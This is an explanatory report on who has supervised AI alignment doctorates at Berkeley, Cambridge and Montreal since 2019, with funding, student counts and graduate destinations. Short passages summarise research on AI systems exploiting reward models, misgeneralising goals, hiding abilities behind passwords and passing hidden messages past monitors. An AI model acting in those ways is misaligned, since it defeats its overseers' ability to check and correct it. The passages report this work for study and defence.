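# University supervisors for AI alignment doctorates since 2019

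## Who could supervise an alignment doctorate around 2019

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Alignment researchers work in companies, nonprofits and universities. Only universities award doctorates, and many organisations still expect the researchers they hire to have one. A doctoral student spends several years on a thesis under one professor, who is formally responsible for the student's research. This professor is called a supervisor in Britain and an advisor in North America.

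Around 2019 very few professors would supervise a doctoral student working on alignment. Since then Berkeley, Cambridge, New York University and MIT have gained professors who do, and several of those professors have gone on leave, moved or started nonprofits. How much one appointment eases the shortage, or one departure worsens it, depends on what a supervisor controls.

### What a supervisor does

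A supervisor has a say in admissions, often finds the money, directs the research, and vouches for the student afterwards. Research direction is the hardest of these for students to get elsewhere. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan attribute its value to feedback. Testing a research idea can easily take six months, and a student working alone may learn only at the end that the idea was poor. An experienced professor can often see this at the outset, so the student gets feedback every week instead of twice a year. Professors also have reason to care, since their own standing rises with their students' publications and jobs. The student accepts a low income but gets three to five years of fairly secure funding and, under a hands-off supervisor, the freedom to work on nearly anything.

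Vouching matters before the doctorate as well as after it. Adam Gleave, the first of those three authors, took his own doctorate at Berkeley and later founded the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI. *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (Gleave, 2020), his guide for applicants, ranks reference letters second only to publications. The guide is dated July 2020, but he went on editing it after that. A mentor outside a university is a poor source of such letters. Gleave warns that mentors at AI Safety Camp, which forms teams around short research projects, are often badly placed to write them. Even Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre with a strong interest in the long-term risks of AI, could not take students directly.

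### Admission in the United States and Britain

Applicants to American doctoral programmes apply to a department. According to Gleave, graduate students in AI screen the applications first, and a shortlist then goes to the professors whom applicants have mentioned or who work on related topics. A colleague of his at Berkeley read 120 applications in one year, spending about eight minutes on each file of 20 to 30 pages. The statement of purpose describes the applicant's research interests without committing to a project. Rachel Freedman, a Berkeley doctoral student, told a panel in November 2021 that some professors prefer not to hear from applicants until the university has accepted them. The panel was held by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps people into the field.

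In the United States, the department admits the student, and the professor who takes the student on usually pays from research grants. Fellowships are the main alternative. For example, the foundation Open Philanthropy's 2020 class of AI fellows included Alex Tamkin, a Stanford student whose advisor was Noah Goodman. A student with a fellowship costs a professor less to accept. Students can also arrive with a general interest in machine learning and settle on alignment later, provided that a professor in the department will supervise it.

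Gleave writes that applicants to British universities usually contact a faculty member before applying, work out a topic together, and submit a proposal of two or three pages. They must seek funding separately, with its own deadlines, and may not get it even if they are offered a place. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on grants from a fund that supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, Gleave, by then one of the fund's managers, explains why it gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a doctorate in computer science. Elders had five offers, including Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College, but little funding remained for foreign students after Brexit, and waiting for the next round of deadlines would have delayed him by a year. Deadlines can also be a problem for new professors. David Krueger received his Cambridge post after many of that year's deadlines had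 passed, so his first applicants were ineligible for most scholarships.

British doctorates take at least three years, and American ones commonly take up to six. Lewis Hammond, another member of the 2021 panel, was about halfway through a British doctorate and already thought it far too short, but students in Britain generally need a concrete reason to extend. American students have to count on a supervisor staying in the same job for longer, since a professor who accepted a student in 2019 might still have been responsible for that student in 2025.

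### Alignment-focused and safety-adjacent professors

The number of alignment supervisors depends on the definition. An alignment-focused professor names alignment, or catastrophic risk from AI, as a main subject of their group and takes doctoral students on it. Stuart Russell, who leads Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), is the clearest example. A safety-adjacent professor works in a related field and will supervise an alignment topic, but alignment is not their group's main subject. The related fields are usually interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network), robustness (keeping a system reliable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and learning from human feedback.

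Lists for prospective students tend to mix alignment specialists with other professors. *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes Martin Wattenberg at Harvard and David Bau at Northeastern, both known for interpretability. The Future of Life Institute recommends its *AI Existential Safety Community* to fellowship applicants looking for a faculty mentor. That list places Russell alphabetically alongside professors whose main field lies elsewhere. This is sensible for applicants, since a wider search can bring more offers, but it makes the lists a poor guide to how many professors had made alignment their subject.

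How much the distinction matters is open to dispute. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), a much-debated essay, roughly models what ordinary academic research adds. The model starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and counts only the fraction of their work that overlaps with long-term safety. It then discounts that work by 80 per cent relative to research aimed directly at alignment. The result is still of the same order as the contribution of the dedicated researchers, though the essay warns against trusting the model's averages. One of its examples is Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many relevant topics without mentioning alignment.

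A commenter on the essay thought the discount much too small. The commenter argued that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else will not help much with its core problems. The commenter credited dedicated researchers with something like 70 per cent of the value of all safety work, and had the impression that most people doing safety research in universities had advisors without much insight into long-term alignment. Neither figure comes from a survey. Both sides could accept the essay's observation that the dedicated field had too few people able to guide and train juniors, while universities had many senior researchers. They disagreed about whether those senior researchers could teach the right thing.

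Stephen Casper, also on the 2021 panel, thought they mostly could. He said that explicit AI safety papers differ from neighbouring work mainly in how they frame the problem, and that students put too much weight on finding a supervisor who works explicitly on safety when they should look for a good one. Gleave and colleagues also rate a good supervisor highly, but they say that a doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will succeed and does very little to teach them to judge whether success would matter for safety, unless other people in the programme care about alignment. A student with a safety-adjacent supervisor can therefore learn the first skill in the department but must learn the second at workshops, in internships or from other students. This is still an alignment doctorate, but it is harder to do well, so safety-adjacent professors should be counted separately from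 those who work explicitly on safety.

A professor's label alone is weak evidence that they work on alignment. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay in favour of making the subject a respected academic field, imagined a university with an endowed chair in "AGI safety" (the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human abilities or better). The commenter suspected that the university would spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing and work the phrase into press releases and CVs. This is partly why the definition of an alignment-focused professor requires students working on the subject.

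### The position in 2021

Before 2019, students looking for a supervisor had to choose mostly from professors whose work was adjacent to safety. Leike (2016), in *AI safety syllabus*, listed fifteen academic groups and four company laboratories, including Russell's group at Berkeley, Max Welling's in Amsterdam and Joshua Tenenbaum's at MIT. He advised students to gain expertise in machine learning or a related field first and turn to safety in the last year or two of the degree. CHAI opened in the same year, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. While it was still forming, Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered in *Interested in AI Alignment?* to find a supportive advisor for anyone who got into Berkeley. He wrote that he could not have made the offer confidently two years earlier, because tenured professors who would accept such a student were hard to find.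 The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced grants from a programme that Elon Musk had seeded with $10 million, including some to academics such as the roboticist Manuela Veloso.

In the 2021 grant report, Gleave wrote that CHAI was the only academic lab with a "critical mass" of people working on technical AI safety, though he did not say how many people that takes. He added that a handful of other labs were at an early stage, and that the field needed many more if it was to grow seriously inside universities. He had ties to CHAI, since Berkeley was his own university and the fund gave CHAI $48,000 for research engineers in the same round.

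Freedman told the panel that when she applied, she wanted one of the top American programmes because she knew of people at Berkeley and Stanford doing relevant research. Pablo Moreno, a fourth panellist, said no one at his university really knew about AI safety. Freedman added that within a few years many more people had become interested, and that working on safety had become acceptable in labs with no explicit safety focus. Her remark is compatible with Gleave's if most of the growth was among safety-adjacent professors, and Gleave's guide for applicants fits that reading. Besides Berkeley, he recommends Dorsa Sadigh and Chelsea Finn at Stanford and Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud at Toronto as advisors for machine-learning work with some connection to beneficial AI.

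With so few places to send people, Gleave had been telling applicants to put "program quality" ahead of the chance to work on the topics they thought important. In the guide, he argued that only the top universities have professors across the whole range of AI, which helps because students often change topic once they know the field better. He added that students learn much of what they know from other students, that published papers in fast-moving areas lag behind what the leading groups already know, and that prestige still seems to count when universities hire faculty. He thought it was worth spending another year or two gaining research experience to get into a top group on a second attempt. In 2021 he stood by the advice but hoped that new labs would mean students no longer had to choose.

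Gleave's first argument for funding more students was that those who came for safety could then work on it. Many were ending up in labs on unrelated topics, and he thought that research directions could be "sticky", partly because teams tend to hire people who have already done similar work. The same grant report describes an award to an anonymous Oxford student whose publications so far had nothing directly to do with the long-term future. The fund made the grant even though Gleave saw about a 25 per cent chance that the student would not turn to more relevant work within three years.

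He also expected graduates of a safety-focused lab to save the six months to a year that others would spend after the degree reading the literature and clarifying their thinking. That is a sixth to a third of the length of the shortest British doctorate. This is one experienced person's estimate, not based on a comparison of graduates. It also assumes that the supervisor knows the alignment literature well enough to pass it on, which a safety-adjacent professor may not.

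Gleave thought the largest benefit of a university lab might be reaching people outside the existing community, though this benefit was also among the least certain. A large share of the people working on AI safety had been influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The fund itself belongs to that movement. Gleave was grateful for its support, but he saw the movement's large share of the field as a failure to reach the much larger pool of AI researchers with no connection to it. A university lab could recruit doctoral students who were curious about safety but knew little about it, and could change the minds of senior colleagues.

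Some people in the field doubted that alignment research should grow in universities at all. In the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter argued that the need to publish pushes researchers towards whatever they can finish with current systems and away from the core difficulties. Another observed that much of the progress in interpretability had come from companies, and strongly expected that a given person would do more as a nonprofit employee than as a graduate student. A third replied that students would on average get better mentorship in a university than in a nonprofit or on their own, but conceded that they would mostly work on irrelevant problems. An alignment-focused supervisor solves that problem, so the objection applies more to doctorates under other professors than to the kind of new labs Gleave had in mind. The harder objection is time, since Gleave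 and colleagues estimate that training a researcher who can lead an agenda takes around five years, and they accept that the route looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI sooner.

Gleave also did not want to fund every lab that asked, and he conceded that mentorship might soon stop being a major bottleneck. He wrote that most of the best academic AI research happened in the top twenty or so universities, and he expected labs elsewhere to attract weaker applicants and have less influence on the field. Cambridge met that standard, but a new safety lab at Stanford or MIT would have excited him more.

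## Berkeley: an existing centre and a new professor

Russell's centre, CHAI, opened in August 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Berkeley gained another supervisor when Jacob Steinhardt joined the Statistics faculty in autumn 2019 and built his own group.

### How the centre trains students

CHAI is part of the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR) and is funded mainly by gifts from independent donors (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*). Its students enter an ordinary Berkeley doctoral programme, usually in electrical engineering and computer sciences, and join the centre through a professor. Some arrive late, such as Rohin Shah, who began a doctorate on program synthesis in 2014 and joined CHAI in his fourth year after deciding that building safe, aligned AI was important.

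CHAI's *Our People* lists ten faculty members, five of whom now work at Berkeley: Russell, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang. The others are at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. Abbeel works mainly on robot learning and has AI safety as one of several interests, while Pierson and Chang apply machine learning to health and social questions. Their work is safety-adjacent at most. Dragan's lab studies how robots should behave around people, but in a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, she described this as a way to do alignment research in the near term, because robots already needed it. By that description, CHAI had two alignment-focused professors at Berkeley, Russell and Dragan.

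Professors at the centre often share students. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell all advised Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now a professor at MIT, according to CHAI's *Spotlights*. In 2016 the four formally described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a robot both pursue the person's goals but only the person knows them. The robot has to work out the goals from the person's behaviour, and can learn faster if the person acts in a way that teaches it.

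In a second paper, in 2017, Hadfield-Menell and his advisers applied the same idea to an off switch. They showed that a robot uncertain about the value of its options is more likely to let a person turn it off. A robot that is certain its plan is good has no reason to let anyone stop it. If it is unsure, a person's decision to switch it off is evidence that the plan is bad, so leaving the switch working can serve the robot's own objective.

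Early methods for solving the cooperative game assumed that the person and the robot were perfectly rational and could agree on a plan beforehand. Hadfield-Menell dropped those assumptions in work with two other students, Jaime Fisac and Vael Gates, under Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. In their version, the person acts to teach the robot, and the robot expects this but allows for human error. CHAI reports that this made the robots more competent collaborators. The project needed robotics, cognitive science and game theory, a wider range than most supervisors cover alone.

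People below the rank of professor give much of the day-to-day guidance. CHAI holds weekly research meetings for graduate students and lists seven research fellows, mostly postdoctoral researchers. At least five work with Russell. He needs the help, since by his own count he had hundreds of invited talks and media appearances in the year to April 2023. The centre's student researchers published 32 papers in the same period.

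Doctoral students also supervise interns. CHAI's list of internship mentors has ten names, although it gives the total as seven, and none is a professor. At least six are doctoral students, including Karim Abdel Sadek, who began only in autumn 2025. Two are postdocs. One postdoc, Ben Plaut, offers projects on training AI agents to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or hold back. Mark Bedaywi, a doctoral student, wants machines that are mathematically guaranteed to cooperate with people.

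Some interns also join the doctoral programme later. As a master's student in Amsterdam, Erik Jenner worked under Gleave, then a doctoral student, on making it easier to interpret reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour during training. Jenner began a doctorate with Russell in 2022. Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li were also interns before they became doctoral students. An internship lets the centre see an applicant's work and gives the applicant a mentor who can write a recommendation letter and whose name Berkeley professors will recognise.

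### Student numbers

CHAI gives start dates for 21 doctoral students who began between 2019 and 2025. Russell appears as a supervisor of 11. The last column combines CHAI's dates with Russell's progress report and BAIR's graduate showcase (2026).

| Year | Began a doctorate | Of these, with Russell as a named supervisor | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2021 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
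| 2022 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026 | not available | not available | 2 |

The four graduates listed under 2023 finished between May 2022 and April 2023. Scott Emmons, another of Russell's students, has finished, but CHAI does not give a date for his degree.

These are minimum figures, since CHAI's alumni list leaves out Andrea Bajcsy, whom Russell names among the four graduates of 2022–23. The start dates are for the doctorate, which may begin well before a student joins the centre. Russell reported two new graduate students in the year to May 2023, whereas four of the students on CHAI's list began their doctorates in 2022.

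Even so, CHAI's intake averages three students a year, which is small for a centre with ten faculty members. It fell from twelve students in 2020–2022 to six in 2023–2025. Late joiners like Shah may narrow the gap, but the figures contain no evidence that CHAI was admitting more students in 2025 than in 2019.

The centre also depends heavily on Russell. Eight of the 21 entries name no supervisor, and Russell appears in 11 of the remaining 13. He co-supervises five of his 11 students with Claire Tomlin, Jiantao Jiao, Sanjit Seshia, Nika Haghtalab or Dragan. Four of those five professors are outside CHAI's core faculty. This helps the centre supervise more students, because a professor who would not start an alignment group may still co-supervise one student. A few students also have their own funding. Cassidy Laidlaw holds a fellowship from the American defence department, and Abdel Sadek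 holds one for research on cooperative AI.

### Steinhardt's group

Steinhardt wrote his Stanford thesis on learning from untrusted data, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*, and was a postdoc at OpenAI before coming to Berkeley. CHAI lists him as an affiliate, not core faculty. His stated goal is to make machine-learning systems reliable and aligned with human values, so he counts as alignment-focused under the definition in the previous section.

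His entry at CHAI divides the work into robustness, reward specification and scalable alignment. Reward specification covers how to infer from data what people value, and how to stop a system from exploiting the gap between what its designers measured and what they wanted. Scalable alignment covers how to oversee models that are too large and too widely used for any one person to reason about in detail.

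He has since added interpretability, truthfulness and forecasting machine learning progress. Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* lists a 2023 early-career fellowship under alignment, for a project to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems.

ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists 80 papers, including some of this work. *LatentQA* (2026), with Alexander Pan and Lijie Chen, teaches language models to translate a network's internal activity into ordinary language. A 2025 paper with Erik Jones and Dragan examines how someone could misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone. Steinhardt also wrote a 2025 workshop paper with Dragan whose other authors include Jessy Lin and Michelle Li, both names on CHAI's list of doctoral students. His group and the centre are separate, but students can work with both.

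The size of the group is harder to establish. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, calls it a leading AI research group but gives no headcount. Counting co-authors would not settle the question, because the papers include both students and colleagues from other labs. None of the 37 Berkeley graduates in the 2026 showcase names Steinhardt, Dragan or Abbeel as an adviser, but the entries are largely in the graduates' own words, so students who did not send one in may be missing. Steinhardt's effect on the number of doctoral places at Berkeley is therefore much less certain than Russell's.

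### Transluce and Google DeepMind

In October 2024 Steinhardt launched Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds open-source tools for examining advanced AI systems. He is its co-founder and chief executive. Its tools include Monitor, an interface that uses AI to help people see and steer what happens inside a language model, according to his speaker profile for a conference in Singapore (SCAI, *Jacob STEINHARDT*, 2025). Monitor is similar to the project Schmidt Sciences had funded the year before, so Transluce continued research he was already doing at Berkeley.

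Steinhardt kept his professorship. SCAI listed both his jobs in April 2025, and LawZero describes him as running the Berkeley group alongside Transluce. He gives both roles himself in *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile for MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. His students therefore kept their supervisor and their standing in the university. They may have lost time with him, since the chief executive of a new lab has less room for weekly feedback. His papers kept appearing in 2025 and 2026, but work often takes a year or more to reach a conference, and a steady flow of papers is weak evidence of how often he meets a second-year student.

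Dragan announced in her talk that she was taking leave from Berkeley to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, because AI had become capable enough that she wanted to work on alignment in industry too. She said she had been a professor for eight years, and she joined the faculty in 2015, so the announcement dates from about 2023. FAR.AI's profile page, *Anca Dragan*, still listed both her Google DeepMind title and her Berkeley associate professorship in July 2026. By those dates, the arrangement has lasted more than two years.

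Dragan kept in contact with Berkeley while on leave. A news digest, Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms Like Bias and Misinformation*, reports second-hand that she would still spend time there leading her lab. Dragan herself said that a couple of her students were still at Berkeley, and her 2025 papers with Steinhardt show that she continued to publish with people there after the move.

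Shared supervision reduced the effect of Dragan's departure on at least one student. Micah Carroll, who began in 2020, had both Dragan and Russell as advisers, so he still had a supervisor when she left. Lawrence Chan had the same two advisers, but he had started working at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in January 2023, before her announcement. Six of Russell's 11 students name no other supervisor, so his departure would affect them more than Dragan's affected Carroll.

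There is no clear record of either professor admitting a doctoral student after taking on the outside role. CHAI does not list Dragan as a supervisor of any student who began after 2020, and it does not list Steinhardt as a supervisor at all. This evidence is thin, because two of the four students who began in 2024 and 2025 name no supervisor, and Steinhardt's students would not necessarily appear on CHAI's list. Dragan is on leave, though, so a lack of new students is to be expected.

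Berkeley gained one alignment-focused professor in 2019 and lost most of another's time about four years later. The second professor is still listed on the faculty, so a count of names would miss that loss.

### Where the graduates went

The table covers the eighteen people identified as having finished a doctorate at the centre, including two who left before 2019. CHAI announced some of their first jobs in 2021, and Russell and BAIR list others. For six graduates, CHAI gives only a current job, which the table treats as their first. The table also covers three former postdocs.

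| First job | Doctoral graduates | Postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| University, as professor | 3: Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) | 2: Karthika Mohan (Oregon State), Erdem Bıyık (Southern California) |
| University, as postdoc | 4: Thomas Gilbert (Cornell Tech), Gates (Stanford), Paria Rashidinejad (Berkeley), Smitha Milli (place not given) | 0 |
| Company | 9: Shah, Michael Dennis, Emmons, Niklas Lauffer (DeepMind, later Google DeepMind); Olivia Watkins, Sam Toyer, Hanlin Zhu (OpenAI); Fisac (Waymo); Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) | 1: Alex Turner (Google DeepMind) |
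| Nonprofit | 2: Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Gleave (FAR.AI) | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 0 |
| No destination given | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row makes the centre's record look better than it is, because alumni pages are less likely to list graduates with no known job. The table omits Chan and Daniel Filan, another of Russell's students, because CHAI still describes them as doctoral students, although it lists them as alumni. Both took jobs at nonprofits, Chan at METR and Filan at MATS.

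The table has no column for Steinhardt's group, since neither his profiles nor the showcase names a graduate. Some of the 18 may still have been his students, because CHAI gives no supervisor for several of them, including Hendrycks.

Half of the doctoral graduates went to companies, and seven of those nine went to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The five most recent graduates, Watkins, Toyer, Emmons, Zhu and Lauffer, all went to one of these two companies. The last graduate to go straight into a professorship was Bajcsy, in the year to April 2023. Graduates who became postdocs have seldom gone on to become professors. Of the former postdocs, Gilbert now runs a company, Gates works at FAR.AI and Milli works at Meta. Fisac moved from the self-driving car company Waymo to a professorship at Princeton.

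With Fisac, four of the 18 now hold faculty posts in which they can supervise doctoral students, and Mohan and Bıyık bring the total to six. Dragan said that Hadfield-Menell and Fisac were running their own alignment groups. Sadigh and Bıyık work on robots that learn from and adapt to people, and Mohan works on causal inference with AI safety as one of her interests, so these three are better counted as safety-adjacent than as alignment supervisors. Russell reports only that Bajcsy was appointed.

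Sadigh left Berkeley in 2017 and has since trained another supervisor, Bıyık, who finished his doctorate under her at Stanford in 2022. He then spent a year as a postdoc at Berkeley under Russell and Dragan before taking up his post in Southern California.

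## Cambridge: a lab opened in 2021 whose head left in 2024

David Krueger became an assistant professor at Cambridge in June 2021 and gave up the post in September 2024, whereas Steinhardt and Dragan kept their Berkeley posts when they took outside jobs. Cambridge had no centre like CHAI whose professors could take over Krueger's students.

He started before finishing his own doctorate. His University of Montreal thesis, supervised by Aaron Courville, is dated December 2021 (Krueger (2021), *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*). By then he had co-written several research agendas for the field and helped organise the AI Safety Unconference, which ran alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

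Krueger's group belonged to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, part of the engineering department. His page there lists the group's subjects as deep learning, AI alignment and AI safety, and describes a broad interest in reducing the risk that out-of-control AI systems cause human extinction. The topics listed include reward gaming, the exploitation of badly specified rewards, which Steinhardt also studies. He therefore counts as alignment-focused under the definition used for Berkeley.

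### Paying for the lab

Krueger's first applicants had missed most of that year's scholarships, so the lab needed outside money to take them, especially those from overseas. Gleave had read a list of the applicants and thought several looked strong.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Krueger $200,000 in April 2021 for students and computing, with few conditions. Gleave saw this freedom as the main risk, because the money could go to a student the fund would have rejected. He accepted the risk because the grant let Krueger make quick offers to students facing short deadlines at competing universities, and because Krueger had a strong incentive to choose well.

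The lab was also short of computing power. It had about two graphics processors (the chips used to train neural networks) for each student, spread across many small servers and workstations. A student told Gleave that the shortage limited the experiments people could run and wasted their time.

The Long-Term Future Fund expected to get up to $120,000 back. It had agreed with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds work on catastrophic risk, that it would receive the first $120,000 of anything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Krueger.

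Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 over four years for Krueger's machine-learning research, the same amount the Long-Term Future Fund gave Amon Elders for a single doctorate. Krueger's CV lists two larger grants, a further $1,000,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If he repaid the full $120,000, the four grants come to about $2.2 million. At Elders's rate, that would cover nearly nine doctorates, with nothing left for computing or other staff.

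Some of his students also had their own funding. Usman Anwar held two fellowships, one from Open Philanthropy and one from the Future of Life Institute, which lists him in its 2022 class (Future of Life Institute's *Usman Anwar*). Nitarshan Rajkumar had a scholarship from Twitter, and Bruno Mlodozeniec was in a joint Cambridge-Tübingen fellowship programme. The lab's grants therefore mattered most for students who could not win a fellowship in time, especially in the first year.

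### The students

At least six doctoral students had Krueger as a supervisor.

| Student | Supervisors | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | Krueger | Final-year student at Cambridge in 2026 |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Krueger, Richard Turner | Student at Cambridge, with papers in 2025 |
| Lauro Langosco | Krueger | Student at Cambridge in 2023 |
| Bruno Mlodozeniec | Turner, Krueger | Student at Cambridge, began January 2023 |
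| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Ferenc Huszár, Krueger | Former member of the group |
| Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui | Krueger | First-year student when the lab wrote his profile |

Most of these details come from the students' own profiles, including *Usman Anwar*, *Bruno Mlodozeniec* and *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. Langosco appears in ERA's *2024 Mentors*, a list of people who have advised a research fellowship on catastrophic risks. In the same list, ERA describes Herbie Bradley as a Cambridge doctoral student who supervised AI safety projects. He wrote papers with Krueger, but ERA does not name his supervisor, so he is not in the table.

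Not all six worked mainly on alignment. Anwar, Krasheninnikov and Langosco describe the safety of advanced AI as their central concern. Rajkumar's profile is mainly about understanding empirically how deep learning works, with some interest in policy, and Mlodozeniec's is about how networks represent structure in data. Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui, of the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, gives his main interest as the empirical theory of deep learning and calls robustness, his contribution to alignment, a "myopic" problem. So even a professor who focuses on alignment may have doctoral graduates who are not alignment researchers.

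The group's best-known paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has Langosco as its first author and Krueger as its last, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group. It concerns systems that learn the wrong goal even though their designers specified the right one, a failure that a better reward would not prevent. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching an object that is always in the same corner during training may learn to go to the corner. Its behaviour looks correct until someone moves the object, when it still goes competently to the corner.

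Krasheninnikov worked on the opposite case, in which the reward is slightly wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, showed that an arbitrarily small error in a reward function can make it unsafe to optimise.

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. If they train for too long, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Anwar helped Thomas Coste, Robert Kirk and Krueger test a partial remedy. They trained several reward models and either took the lowest score for each answer or marked down answers on which the reward models disagreed.

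They tried this with two ways of optimising answers. According to Mila's profile *David Scott Krueger*, which includes the paper's abstract, using the cautious score to choose the best of many candidate answers almost eliminated the problem and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. With reinforcement learning, the method reduced the problem, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. Both results held when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. A larger reward model replaced human judges throughout, so the experiment did not test whether people would prefer the answers.

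The same students later moved towards language models and their evaluation. Krasheninnikov lists a 2024 paper on password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use them to test methods for finding hidden abilities. Anwar led *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), an agenda of more than 150 pages with 41 co-authors. It sets out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions, many of which could serve as thesis topics elsewhere.

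The lab also trained people who never took a Cambridge doctorate. After a Cambridge master's degree, Bush worked for Krueger as a research assistant alongside Anwar, then started a doctorate at Oxford. Karim Abdel Sadek was an intern in the lab during his master's degree in Amsterdam, and ERA's *Our Fellows* describes his project there as a way to reduce goal misgeneralization by choosing training environments automatically. He is the student who joined Russell at Berkeley in 2025. Counting only the six doctorates therefore understates Krueger's influence on who entered the field.

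The doctoral students are harder to trace than CHAI's graduates. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group lists Rajkumar as a former member but gives no job for him, though it does for nearly everyone else on the list, so it is unclear whether he completed the degree. Langosco was already publishing with Krueger in 2022, so he has probably finished or left by now. Mlodozeniec had been enrolled for only 20 months when Krueger left. Anwar expects to finish soon and asks on his website for suggestions about what to do next.

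### The taskforce and the move

From September to December 2023, Krueger was a research director at the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. He worked on methods for evaluating advanced AI systems. In *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, an interview published in November 2023 by ai@cam, the university's AI programme, he argued that developers were mostly assessing their own work and that government should be involved.

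The interview describes him as leading his Cambridge group at the same time, so his students still had a supervisor, though they probably saw less of him. Four months is a ninth of the shortest British doctorate, which is a lot for a first-year student to lose, because a supervisor's advice on choosing a project matters most then. The group's publications show little sign of lasting harm. The reward-model and password-locked papers both appeared at major conferences in 2024, though much of the work on the first must have come before he joined the taskforce.

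His departure in September 2024 was more serious. A student whose supervisor leaves can follow them to the new university, find a new supervisor, or stay enrolled and work with the old one at a distance. Anwar did the last of these. In 2026 he was still at the Cambridge lab and named Krueger as his supervisor, more than a year after Krueger moved to Montreal. Anwar's fellowships were in his own name, so his income probably did not depend on Krueger's grants. An American student paid from a supervisor's grant would have had less protection.

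Krasheninnikov, Mlodozeniec and Rajkumar each had a second supervisor who remained at Cambridge. Mlodozeniec's was Turner, whom his profile lists first. Turner also co-wrote Krasheninnikov's 2025 paper on how language models encode the order in which they learned things, but not his earlier papers with Krueger. Turner may have become more involved in Krasheninnikov's work after Krueger left. Anwar, Langosco and Siddiqui name only Krueger as a supervisor, and any of them who had not finished by September 2024 had no second supervisor at Cambridge.

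After he left, Krueger continued to publish with his Cambridge students. He is the last author of a 2026 paper by Anwar and others on detecting hidden messages between AI systems. Its method checks whether a message helps the intended recipient with a task more than it helps an outside monitor. Krueger did not co-write Anwar's other 2026 paper, on keeping a model's written reasoning readable to monitors. By that stage of a doctorate, a good student has colleagues who can give much of the advice a supervisor would. Students who had been there for only a year or two when he left were in a weaker position.

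Cambridge does not appear to have replaced Krueger with another alignment-focused professor. Turner and Huszár, who were already there, covered for him with his students. Mlodozeniec's interests under Turner, in probabilistic modelling and how networks generalise, are useful for safety but do not make Turner's group an alignment group. Cambridge also had researchers on neighbouring subjects, such as Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who in 2024 was evaluating AI capabilities at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A new applicant could still find a supervisor there whose work is related to safety, but not a lab like Krueger's.

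Gleave thought the $200,000 grant was only just worth making for its short-term effects alone. Most of the case for it rested on the wider influence he expected a lasting lab to have. The lab lasted three years and three months, so much of that longer-term benefit is missing at Cambridge, although the people it trained may still provide some of it elsewhere.

### Montreal and Evitable

Krueger joined the University of Montreal as an assistant professor in November 2024 and is a core member of Mila, the AI institute where he trained. CIFAR's *David Krueger* records his 2025 appointment to a research chair under Canada's national AI strategy, and Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger* lists him under its programme on trustworthy AI. His research interests, which focus on alignment, did not change with the move.

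Krueger's group at Mila is so far much smaller than the one he had at Cambridge. In February 2026, his Mila profile listed one doctoral student and one collaborating researcher. The student's entry has a separate line for a principal supervisor, which suggests Krueger is the second supervisor. Such lists often lag, and a professor who arrives in November can admit few students before the following autumn. MATS's *David Krueger* also presents him as a mentor, but a MATS placement is short and does not lead to a degree.

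Krueger is on leave from the university for 2026 and is not accepting new students. He has now left one university and gone on leave from another while supervising Anwar's doctorate.

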